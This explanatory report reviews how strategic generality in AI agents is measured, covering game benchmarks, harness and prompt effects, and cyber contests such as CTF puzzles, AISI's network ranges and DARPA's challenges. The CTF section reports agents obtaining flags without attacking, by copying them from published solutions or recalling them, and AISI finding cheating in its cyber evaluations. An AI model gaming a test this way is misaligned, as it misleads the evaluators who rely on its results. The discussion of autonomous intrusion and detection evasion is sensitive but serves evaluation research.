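| GPT-6 Astra (OpenCode) | 56.1 | 76.2 | 5.88 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (OpenCode) | 51.1 | 72.5 | 6.30 | 25.2 |
| Average student | 31.2 | 43.6 | 2.72 | 10.4 |
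| GPT-5 Mini (OpenCode) | 22.3 | 34.0 | 1.83 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still outscore the best agent. The 2.5-point gap only weakly supports this because they picked the highest-scoring student separately for each game. The agent's figure averages the best attempts from three runs, and picking the best of 25 runs would raise it. The agent's average attempt was also better than the best students' average attempt. On the other hand, the students could not use code, while some agents wrote programs to infer the hidden rules. The results do show that the best agents clearly outperformed the typical student.

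A control condition helps show that the agents learned from experience. With nothing kept between attempts, Claude Opus 5 had a learning gain of −5.1 and Kimi K3 had a gain of 0.3. With the full record of earlier attempts in the prompt, their gains rose to 11.4 and 16.9, respectively.

Other methods turned the record into lessons, workflows or a revised prompt. The full record beat all of them with Kimi K3, but two methods that stored lessons produced slightly higher gains with Claude Opus 5. Averaged over three models, the full record gave the largest learning gain but a lower best score than two of the other methods.

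The gem-making run shows how a summary can block learning. The agent tried to fuse jade and opal and got worthless slag. Its revised prompt then included a rule against any fusion at that tier or the next, which ruled out combinations the agent had not tried. A model given the full record can at least detect that this rule is based on one failure.

Half the games change their characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the underlying rule. For these games, Li and colleagues compared models' learning slopes over ten attempts with and without the changes. Claude Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51 with the changes, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.90 to 2.23. In a game about serving dishes to a king, GPT-5 Mini repeatedly chose the first dish on the menu, although the menu changed and the king sometimes rejected the dish. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted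 and worked out that sourness did not matter to him.

The king is a character in the game, not an opponent. His tastes stay the same after the player discovers them, so this result also concerns novelty.

In the ten games that stay fixed, agents built on Claude Opus 5 repeated their actions from one attempt to the next more than the three best students per game did. The average similarity between consecutive attempts was 0.66 for the agents and 0.54 for the students. This repetition may still matter in contests, because a responsive opponent could easily predict an agent that repeats whatever worked last time. The students also set a new personal best immediately after a setback more often, in 13 of 39 cases (33%) compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. That second comparison is shaky because there are few human cases and the researchers chose these students for their high best scores.

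### Known and hidden strategies in GENSTRAT

Shadarevian and colleagues measured what a model gains from knowing its opponent by replacing the opponent with a program. Three language models wrote complete strategies for both seats in 20 of the GENSTRAT card games, using one version of the rulebook that described the program's strategy and one that didn't. When the cards were the same, knowing the program's strategy improved results by 0.72 chips per deal (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30).

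In five games, the researchers could calculate the best response to each program exactly, so they could also score how fully a model exploited it:

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{u-u_{\text{worst}}}{u_{\text{best}}-u_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here *u* is what the model earned, and the other two terms are what the worst and best possible responses would earn. An efficiency of 1 means the model earned as much as any player could expect to earn against that program.

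| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.90) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.84) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 (0.24 to 0.79) |

Values slightly above 1 are due to chance. The two frontier models could therefore work out an almost perfect response to a strategy when told what it was. Llama's efficiency did not improve, but the interval is wide enough to include some benefit.

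GPT-5.4's score of 0.81 mostly reflects how well a sensible player does against an unknown opponent, not how much of the opponent's strategy it had learned. The model had no memory of earlier deals, so it had only a few of the opponent's actions to go on. The drop from 1.02 to 0.81 is more useful because it estimates how much GPT-5.4 could gain by learning the program's strategy over many deals. That gain is about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best responses for GPT-5.4, and about three tenths for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

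Shadarevian and colleagues also had a language model rate the reasoning behind 9,778 moves from the tournament. Reasoning about hidden cards was associated with higher winnings in games where hidden cards matter most, and deeper planning was associated with higher winnings where planning matters most. They found no such association for reasoning about the opponent. This may be due more to the format than to the models, since a single deal gives a player little evidence about the opponent and little time to use it.

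The programs never changed their strategies, so even a version with many deals would test only whether a model can learn a fixed opponent's strategy. Learning that is a step towards adapting to a responsive opponent, which could change its play as soon as the model began to profit.

### A hundred hands of poker

Game Arena's poker tournament comes closer to testing this. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 100-hand sessions with a full history to see how models adapt to an opponent over time. The history showed the opponent's cards even after a fold, so models had much more information than in ordinary poker, where a successful bluff usually stays hidden.

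The published results give each model's average winnings and betting habits over all its hands. They do not compare early hands with late ones, so they cannot show whether any model played better at the end of a session than at the beginning.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a losing record against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player in the tournament, which suggests that Gemini adapted poorly. GPT-5 mini raised almost every time it acted first, about 50 times per session, so Gemini could have noticed within 20 hands that these raises revealed very little about GPT-5 mini's cards. The evidence is indirect because the published folding rates are averages over all opponents. Gemini may have changed its play against GPT-5 mini, but not enough.

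Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released the record of every action, so other researchers can compare the first and second halves of each session. This comparison will only detect large effects. GPT-5.2's overall win rate has a 95% interval of about ±7 big blinds per 100 hands. The interval for the difference between the halves would be about ±14, assuming the halves are independent, and 14 big blinds per 100 hands is nearly a third of GPT-5.2's average winnings.

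In a zero-sum game, flat winnings don't rule out learning, because two models that improve equally fast may win as much at the end as at the beginning. Testers could check whether one model has learned by replaying the late hands with the earlier history removed from its prompt. If the model then wins less, the history was helping.

### Repeated games and competing programs

Some studies let a model respond to the same opponent over many rounds, but the best-known ones tested older models. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and other models played ten rounds of games with two choices per player against other models, simple programs and people.

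GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but if the other player defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 kept defecting. It did worse in the "battle of the sexes", where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. A fair solution is to take turns. When playing with a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could predict the alternation when asked. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

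GPT-4's main difficulty in this game was therefore acting on what it had learned about the other player. This matters for any test of adaptation, since a model may describe its opponent's habits correctly and still fail to exploit them. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and these games are much simpler than poker, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The battle of the sexes is also only partly adversarial, because it rewards cooperation.

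In *CodeClash* (2025), John Yang and colleagues had models write programs that competed against one another in one of six arenas, including poker and a battle between snakes. Each tournament lasted 15 rounds. Before each round, the models could edit their code, using logs from earlier rounds, so each model faced an opponent that could respond to its play.

Across 1,680 tournaments with eight models, Yang and colleagues found that the models shared basic weaknesses in strategic reasoning and that their code became increasingly messy and repetitive. The best models lost every round against programs written by human experts. The models tested were from 2025, and models have become much better at coding since then.

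Better results in CodeClash could come from better code or from a better understanding of the rival. A model may fix its own bugs between rounds, which would help it against any opponent. Testers could separate the two by playing each new version against the current rival and against programs the model has never faced. If the new version gains only against the current rival, the model has adapted to that rival.

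## How much of a score comes from the prompt, the harness or training on games?

Strategic generality means doing well without domain-specific tuning, but every agent has had some preparation, so a tester has to specify which kinds are allowed. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 that shows how much that choice matters. There, 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games: Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields; a three-player prisoner's dilemma with chat before each round; the word-association game Codenames; and Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf.

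The team In2AI ranked first across the first three games with an agent built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters. The agent led both the small-model division and the division without a size limit, where it finished ahead of agents that used GPT-5. In2AI had trained it on these games by reinforcement learning, so the result is good evidence that such training works but almost no evidence that Qwen3-8B is a better general strategist than GPT-5. The lead in the unlimited division was also small, with a rating of 38.0 against 37.1 for second place.

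Preparation can enter a score in six places, and testers can control some of them much better than others.

| Source of preparation | Example | Can a tester see it? | Can a tester control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Books and forum posts about poker | Rarely, because most developers do not publish their data | Only indirectly, by using new games |
| Reinforcement learning on games | Practice matches against copies of the model | Only if the developer discloses it | Not in a finished model, though a tester can train an open model further and measure the effect |
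| Prompt | Advice on when to bluff | Yes, except for instructions the provider adds | Yes |
| Memory | A record of earlier hands | Yes, except for hidden reasoning that the provider stores | Mostly |
| Tools | A program that runs code | Yes | Yes, in the tester's own harness |
| Thinking time | Reasoning before each move | Partly, through token counts and bills | Partly, through effort settings that mean different amounts in different models |

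### Training on games

New games rule out memorised solutions, but a model may still have practised on similar games. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how far such practice carries over. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by self-play (playing against copies of itself). The training games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a miniature version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The test games were a larger relative of each: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and a bigger version of Hanabi. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and by 22.9% in the bigger Hanabi.

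These test games resemble the training games, so the gains are weak evidence about very different contests. But resemblance does not seem to explain all of the gains, because a model trained only on Kuhn poker did almost as well at Connect Four as one trained only on tic-tac-toe. On a scale that normalises the payoffs, the poker model scored 27.6 when it moved first and 12.7 when it moved second, compared with 30.7 and 14.9 for the tic-tac-toe model. Both may have learned some general planning, or only how to answer in the required format. Training gave a reward of 0.05 for a correctly formatted move, but deducted 10 points for an incorrect one and ended the game.

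Yuan and colleagues also report gains outside games, when several copies of the model discuss exam questions. The average gain over seven tests was about 3.5 percentage points when the copies debated and 3 points when they cooperated. The largest gain, 10 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, is three more correct answers out of 30.

Scores depend heavily on the training opponent. Training the tic-tac-toe model against a fixed expert instead of itself raised its tic-tac-toe scores from 75.3 and 32.1 to 88.0 and 42.0, but its Connect Four scores fell to 20.4 and 5.7. The Kuhn poker model trained against a fixed opponent scored exactly zero in every other game. A zero even in tic-tac-toe suggests that this model had stopped producing usable moves, rather than just choosing bad ones.

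Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, also found that self-play was the best source of practice. Their Qwen2-7B model won only 5.4% of its games against the strongest search program, so those games contained few good moves to learn from. After self-play on six games, it won about 55% of its matches against GPT-4. But it was tested on the same six games, so the result shows the effect of tuning and not how well the skill transfers to other games.

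One MINDGAMES team had a similar problem with narrow practice. Its agents learned to beat particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto, and in the prisoner's dilemma they ended up always defecting.

A developer could train a model through self-play on hundreds of card games without announcing it. If the skill carried over to many kinds of contests, it would be strategic generality, however the model acquired it. If it carried over only to other card games, a benchmark of new card games would overstate how general the model is. Testers can't tell which happened from card-game scores alone, so they also need games from a different family.

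### Advice in the prompt

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues aimed to keep their Game Arena prompts as minimal and neutral as possible. Their chess prompt contains the position, the earlier moves and an instruction to play the strongest legal move. The poker prompt, which they developed with professional players, contains much more help. It includes advice to start from equilibrium play and an instruction to explain each decision using ideas such as pot odds (the price of a call compared with the size of the pot).

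They had sensible reasons for this. A model that knows only that it is playing poker might try to protect its chips or play entertainingly, and its results would then be a poor measure of its skill. In pilot experiments, models also often gave no strategic justification unless the prompt asked for one. But telling a model to "start from equilibrium play" goes further than giving it the objective "maximise your expected winnings". It is expert advice on how to achieve that objective, so a model gets credit for following a strategy even if it would not have thought of it.

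Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded far too often even with the advice, so the advice does not guarantee good play. A second run with only the objective in the prompt would show how much the advice adds for each model.

Testers have no experts to consult on a newly generated game, but they can still give the agent general advice, such as "Work out what a perfect opponent would do, then look for mistakes," which applies to any two-player zero-sum game. They can separate general prompting from domain-specific tuning by asking whether the same words would make sense in the next game. Advice about pot odds, for example, would not make sense in a negotiation.

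The format of the information can also help a model. Game Arena's poker records follow the layout of a popular poker site, which models have probably seen many times in training. The chess prompt gives each position in two notations because some early models had trouble with one of them. These choices are reasonable when the aim is to measure strategy rather than reading ability, but a new game has no familiar notation to help the model.

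### Memory, added structure and legal moves

Most of the top agents in MINDGAMES's unlimited division had no training on the games. They relied on stronger models, and several used extra structure in the harness, the software that gives a model its observations and carries out its moves. All three leading agents for Secret Mafia in that division kept an explicit record of the game state. In the division for small models, four of the six top entries used training. The team STARS used none and came second there across the first three games by having its model write code to track the game and check possible moves.

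Adding components to the harness sometimes made agents worse. One team added a layer for memory and deduction to its Secret Mafia agent, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games. Another team found that an 8-billion-parameter model performed worse with a memory module than with a simpler design. *MINDGAMES* suggests that models without suitable training write unreliable summaries and then act on them.

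The size of these effects is uncertain because the results are self-reported, and percentages such as 25% and 16.7% could come from as few as 12 games. Other teams also reported large gains from the agent's structure, without attributing them to training. One split its agent into a part that assessed the situation and a part that chose the action, and reported results 4.7 times as good as with a single part. A poor score with one elaborate harness therefore doesn't show that the model is weak.

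A good harness prevents illegal moves, among other things. Eight of the twelve top-three places across the competition's two tracks and two divisions went to agents that checked or constrained their output. Avoiding errors was a major advantage because so many opponents made them. In the final stage, 38.6% of Codenames games ended because a player gave an illegal clue, and about half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The top small-model agent in Secret Mafia made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but opponents made errors in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. Secret Mafia games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve.

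Rankings in Secret Mafia therefore mostly reflected which agents avoided errors. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". The organisers propose that a ranking should not count as a measure of strategy if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that end early typically last less than half the expected length.

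### Thinking time

Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in four model families, using the GENSTRAT card games. Both versions of a model faced the same opponents with the same deals, which gave 260 pairs of results. High effort won more chips in all four families, with gains ranging from 0.06 chips a game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was statistically significant.

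Even if effort made no difference, high effort would come out ahead in all four families about one time in 16, so the evidence for a general benefit is suggestive but not strong. With an average of only 65 pairs per family, the comparison could also easily miss a moderate gain. The 0.53-chip difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro is about twice the gap between first and sixth place in the main tournament, so the choice of effort setting could change the order of the best models.

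Game Arena used each provider's default settings, which shows what an ordinary customer would get but doesn't give the models equal thinking time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues partly make up for this by plotting each model's strength against its cost. The best-value models were broadly similar in chess and Werewolf but different in poker. This kind of plot is more informative than a single score because it shows what a model achieves at a given price.

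### Programs written by models

A model can also write a program that chooses its moves. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash improve such programs through repeated cycles of variation and selection, as in evolutionary computing. In each cycle, the model proposed a change to the code, and the system ran the new version and recorded how well it played.

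Each program had two parts. A general search method, the same for every game, chose which lines of play to explore. The other part was a set of rules of thumb, which the model wrote from each game's rules, for suggesting promising moves, estimating who was ahead and guessing hidden cards.

A strong program might owe its results to either part. To isolate the search method, the researchers compared it with PUCT, the type of tree search used in AlphaZero, while both used the same rules of thumb:

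$$\text{Amp}(m)=\frac{F(m,\kappa)-F(\text{PUCT},\kappa)}{U_{\max}-F(\text{PUCT},\kappa)}$$

Here *F* is the average payoff, *m* is the new search method, κ is the set of rules of thumb, and *U*max is the highest possible payoff in the game. The researchers also limited the result to between −1 and 1. For example, if the highest possible payoff is 1 and the average payoff is 0.2 with PUCT and 0.4 with the new method, the new method gains 0.2 out of a possible 0.8 and scores 0.25.

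The programs evolved on 50 games. The researchers then compared the resulting search methods with 15 established ones, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. The table gives averages over five independent runs.

| Test games | Number of games | Games in which the new method ranked above PUCT | Games in which it ranked above its closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 50 | 65.2% | 58.7% |
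| Existing games not used in training | 19 | 62.2% | 52.4% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Games with neural networks in place of the rules of thumb | 17 | 52.9% | 52.9% (PUCT) |

The new search method's advantage over PUCT was about as large in unfamiliar games as in the training games, which is good evidence that the method is general. But its lead over the next-best method was often small, and with neural networks it did not beat PUCT by more than the margin of error.

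All these rivals were general search methods, like the evolved programs. Specialist programs won nearly every game at medium and high settings. Even against specialists at their easiest settings, the evolved programs scored only 32% to 41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board, and at most 7% in chess. Li, Schultz and colleagues conclude that better search cannot make up for not knowing how to judge a position.

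The program also had a weakness in games with hidden information. In Leduc poker, its best version had an exploitability of 0.91, and adding the component that inferred the opponent's cards from their actions raised this to 1.21. Such inferences can help against an ordinary player, but a skilled opponent can deliberately mislead the program.

### Does a program count as the agent's own ability?

There is a good case for counting a solver that the agent writes itself as part of the agent's ability. An agent that reads a new rulebook, writes a solver and plays the solver's moves has adapted to the game without human help. Its opponents face the agent and its solver together, so a test that bans code would underestimate the agent.

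However, a solver works only when the agent can simulate the contest. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 card games exactly, so an agent with the same computing power might play those games perfectly by writing a similar solver. Its score would then measure programming more than judgement about bluffing, and would be weak evidence of how well it would handle a negotiation whose possible moves nobody can list. Human work may also account for much of a score. In the study by Li, Schultz and colleagues, researchers designed the program's structure, chose the training games and built checks to stop the programs from looking at hidden cards.

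How a program is classified should depend on when it was written and for what purpose. A solver that the agent writes after seeing the rules, within a stated budget, should count as the agent's own work. A general search method supplied in advance is part of the harness, and a program that developers prepared for the particular game is domain-specific tuning.

### Two scores and their budgets

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. A capable model looks weak if testers do too little of it, but too much help with one game makes the model look more general than it is. Testers should therefore report two scores.

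One score should come from a minimal harness that gives every model the same rules, objective, observations, required answer format and number of retries for invalid moves, but no strategic advice or tools. The GENSTRAT harness is close to this, and its scores are suitable for comparing models.

The other score should come from the best general-purpose harness the testers can find. It may include memory, code and carefully written prompts, but it must work unchanged in every game. Testers should choose it using practice games and fix it before drawing the test games, because trying ten harnesses on the test games and reporting the highest score would be a form of tuning. This score is a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone else may find a better harness. The two scores can differ widely, as with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

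Testers should report each score with its budget, including the reasoning setting, the tokens and computing time used, the cost, and any practice allowed. They should also publish how often agents made invalid moves. Neither score removes the effects of training, so testers should state what the developer has disclosed about training on games, or that it has disclosed nothing.

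## What do cyber contests measure that games do not?

An agent attacking a computer network has no rulebook or list of legal moves, unlike an agent playing the card games in earlier sections. It has to find out which machines and programs exist and which of countless possible commands are worth trying, and a single attempt can last many hours. Cyber contests therefore test exploration and persistence much more than card games do, but most test adaptation to an opponent much less, because nobody defends the target while the agent works.

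### Three formats

In capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, organisers hide a secret text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or machine, and the agent has to recover it. The organisers choose the flaw in advance and do nothing during the attempt, so the agent has no opponent. Human teams often race each other to solve these puzzles, but one team's progress does not make the puzzle harder for another.

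A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent moves from machine to machine towards a goal, such as control of the whole network. The defender makes most decisions during setup, such as which passwords, access rules and software updates to use. Some ranges add software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. But usually nobody investigates the intrusion, removes the intruder or changes the network in response.

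In attack-and-defence contests, every team runs its own copy of the same services and tries to break into the other teams' copies. Opponents repair flaws and counterattack, so an attack that worked in one round may fail in the next. Of the three formats, only this one always includes the responsive opponent that a test of strategic generality needs.

### What a captured flag is evidence of

Many agents fail CTF puzzles after getting part of the way, and a score based only on flags hides that progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark that gives partial credit. It takes ten challenges from a public website and uses published solutions to divide each into checkpoints, such as gaining a first login or full administrator rights. Ten models attempted every challenge three times, with at most 60 steps per attempt.

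The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the second-best completed 22%. Agents did best on challenges that followed a common pattern, where a flaw in a website leads to a login and then to administrator rights. They did worst when they had to find something unusual or combine clues over many steps. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, they often repeated failing commands, started over or redid work whose results they had not saved.

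This is clear evidence of poor adaptation, but only in cheaper and older models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The most advanced models of 2026 do far better on such puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level CTF tasks in April 2026. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

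DeepRed's scores also depend on a language model that read summaries of the attempts and marked the checkpoints. Its agreement with human markers was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was close to the 0.78 between pairs of human markers. The checkpoints follow one published solution, so an agent that found another route might get too little credit. The designers did not see this happen in the attempts they checked by hand.

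An agent can capture the flag without carrying out an attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the full records of 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. For each flag, the study checked where it first appeared and whether the agent had successfully attacked the target before then.

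| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| The record shows a successful attack | 72.9% |
| The agent worked out the flag by reasoning, which people verified | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The last group contains 171 flags. Of these, 151 were exposed in the environment, and 17 were flags the agent remembered or looked up. For example, one agent could not reach its target, so it copied the flag from the organisers' published solution online. Another could not download the program it needed to examine, but called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

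Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points. This count is probably too strict, since working out a flag by reasoning can show real skill, particularly in cryptography. It also changed the order of the models, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.60, but the six models' original scores were similar enough that small changes could easily reorder them. The share of flags backed by neither an attack nor reasoning depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. It was 31% on Cybench, a widely used set of professional-level challenges, and 8.6% on a smaller set called CTFTiny.

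Language models made most of these judgements too. Security researchers rechecked 92 attempts without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of those that none had. The exact shares are uncertain, but counting flags clearly overstates how often agents carried out the intended attack. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

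New challenges reduce the problem of remembered solutions. Milner and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents solved 14.4% of an established set of challenges but only 6.3% of challenges from live competitions. Some of this difference may be because the live challenges were harder. Using new challenges does not prevent flags from being exposed, and exposed flags were nearly nine times as common in the records as flags that agents remembered or looked up.

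### Long attacks on undefended networks

AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether agents can carry out a long attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

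No model had completed either range in February 2026, but one had completed both by May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table also uses AISI's April report and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | The Last Ones: complete solves | Cooling Tower: complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
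| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in the May report | None in the first report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10, so the later version of Mythos Preview may not be twice as reliable as the first. The broader rise in performance is much more certain. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

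Partial scores on these ranges are easy to misread. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a run that completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Because the later steps take longer, those 22 covered only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated an expert would need. A model can also fail for a reason unrelated to a range's main subject. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

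Results improve steadily with the amount of computing the agent may use. The paper found that the number of steps completed grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes):

$$\text{steps} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so its *b* is about 6, and each additional six steps takes ten times as many tokens. If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to average 22 steps, which the first version of Mythos Preview achieved with 100 million. AISI saw no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens, but nobody has shown that the pattern holds up to a billion.

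A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An agent that fails under a smaller token limit may therefore have failed only because the tester stopped it early.

AISI warns that these ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for actions that would set off security alerts. An agent that sets off a hundred alerts therefore scores as well as one that works quietly. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack, an agent that always succeeded on the undefended network would succeed only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Success on these ranges is good evidence of persistence and planning over many steps, but not of the ability to get past a competent defender.

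### Networks with stronger defences

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports the first results from a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The agent started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had a separate workstation, and software automatically blocked suspicious activity on individual machines.

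Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault ended one other run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time. Even with so few runs, the 95% intervals put both Astra models' success rates in this setup above 70%.

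Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. The models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy is the best evidence here that models can adapt to an unfamiliar target. The models had no internet access, and there was no published solution for them to remember. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the network took five months to build and that models beat it the first time AISI used it. But Zero Energy is a single network, so this result is weaker evidence of breadth than the same success rate across fifty different networks would be.

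The result also has important limits. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. Nobody was watching for intruders, and neither a person nor an AI system responded to the attack. The automatic protection could block an action, but it could not investigate what the agent was doing and change the network to stop it.

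Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the tests are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its results a conservative estimate, partly because better software around the model or a larger budget could improve them. Future versions will test agents from outside and inside the network.

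Some tests suggest that AI agents are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking into systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short task.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

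Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This need not conflict with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network, because the two tests used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Testers should list a target's defences rather than just call it hardened.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI agents in several ranges, some with defences on individual machines. The agents sometimes changed their attacks to get past these defences, which is a limited form of adaptation to resistance. But they left warning signs that a defender could have used, and their results varied widely from run to run. The results are from June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

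### When opponents can repair and counterattack

The US defence research agency DARPA built a contest around responsive opponents before language models could take part. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven computer systems competed for about ten hours without human help. Each system ran its own copy of a set of programs that DARPA had written with hidden flaws. It had to repair its own copies, keep them working for ordinary users and break into its rivals' copies. Every few minutes, a new round began, and the organisers scored each program as

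$$\text{score} = A \times S \times E, \qquad E = 1+\frac{k}{6}$$

Here *A* is availability, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the program still worked and how fast it ran. *S* is security, which is 2 if no rival broke in during the round and 1 if any did. *E* rewards successful attacks, and *k* is the number of rivals, out of six, whose copy of the program the system broke into.

Multiplying the three parts stopped a system from winning by attack alone. A system that broke into every rival's copy of a program doubled its score for that program, but it still scored zero if its own copy had stopped working. Switching off a vulnerable program was therefore a useless defence. A badly made repair could also lower the score more than the flaw did, because anything that slowed the program or removed features reduced *A*.

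Installing even a perfect repair took the program out of service for a round, which scored zero. Suppose a rival is breaking into a fully working program every round, and the system isn't attacking anyone through that program. The program earns 100 points a round. If the system installs a repair that stops the attacks, the program earns 0 in the first round and 200 in each later one, so the system breaks even after two rounds and gains from then on. But if no rival has found the flaw, the program is already earning 200 a round, and installing the repair loses 200 points with no gain.

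The right choice therefore depended on what the rivals had discovered. Rivals could also examine a repaired program, so a repair might reveal a flaw they had missed and let them attack it in other systems' unrepaired copies. CTF puzzles and undefended ranges don't involve such decisions.

Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, malfunctioned partway through the final but still won, partly because it kept earning points for leaving working programs alone. It then entered the human attack-and-defence contest at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last. Ranking the seven machines only against each other could not have shown that the best of them was still weaker than expert human teams.

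The Cyber Grand Challenge measured adaptation to opponents well, but it did not measure strategic generality. Although the individual programs were new, the teams had spent years building systems tuned to this one contest, which used a simplified operating system made for it.

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software and encouraged teams to build on language models. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The systems earned points for finding flaws and making working repairs. They did not attack one another, so a rival could outscore a system but couldn't force it to change its plans. The contest therefore tested useful defensive skill on realistic software, but it tested adaptation to opponents less than its predecessor did.

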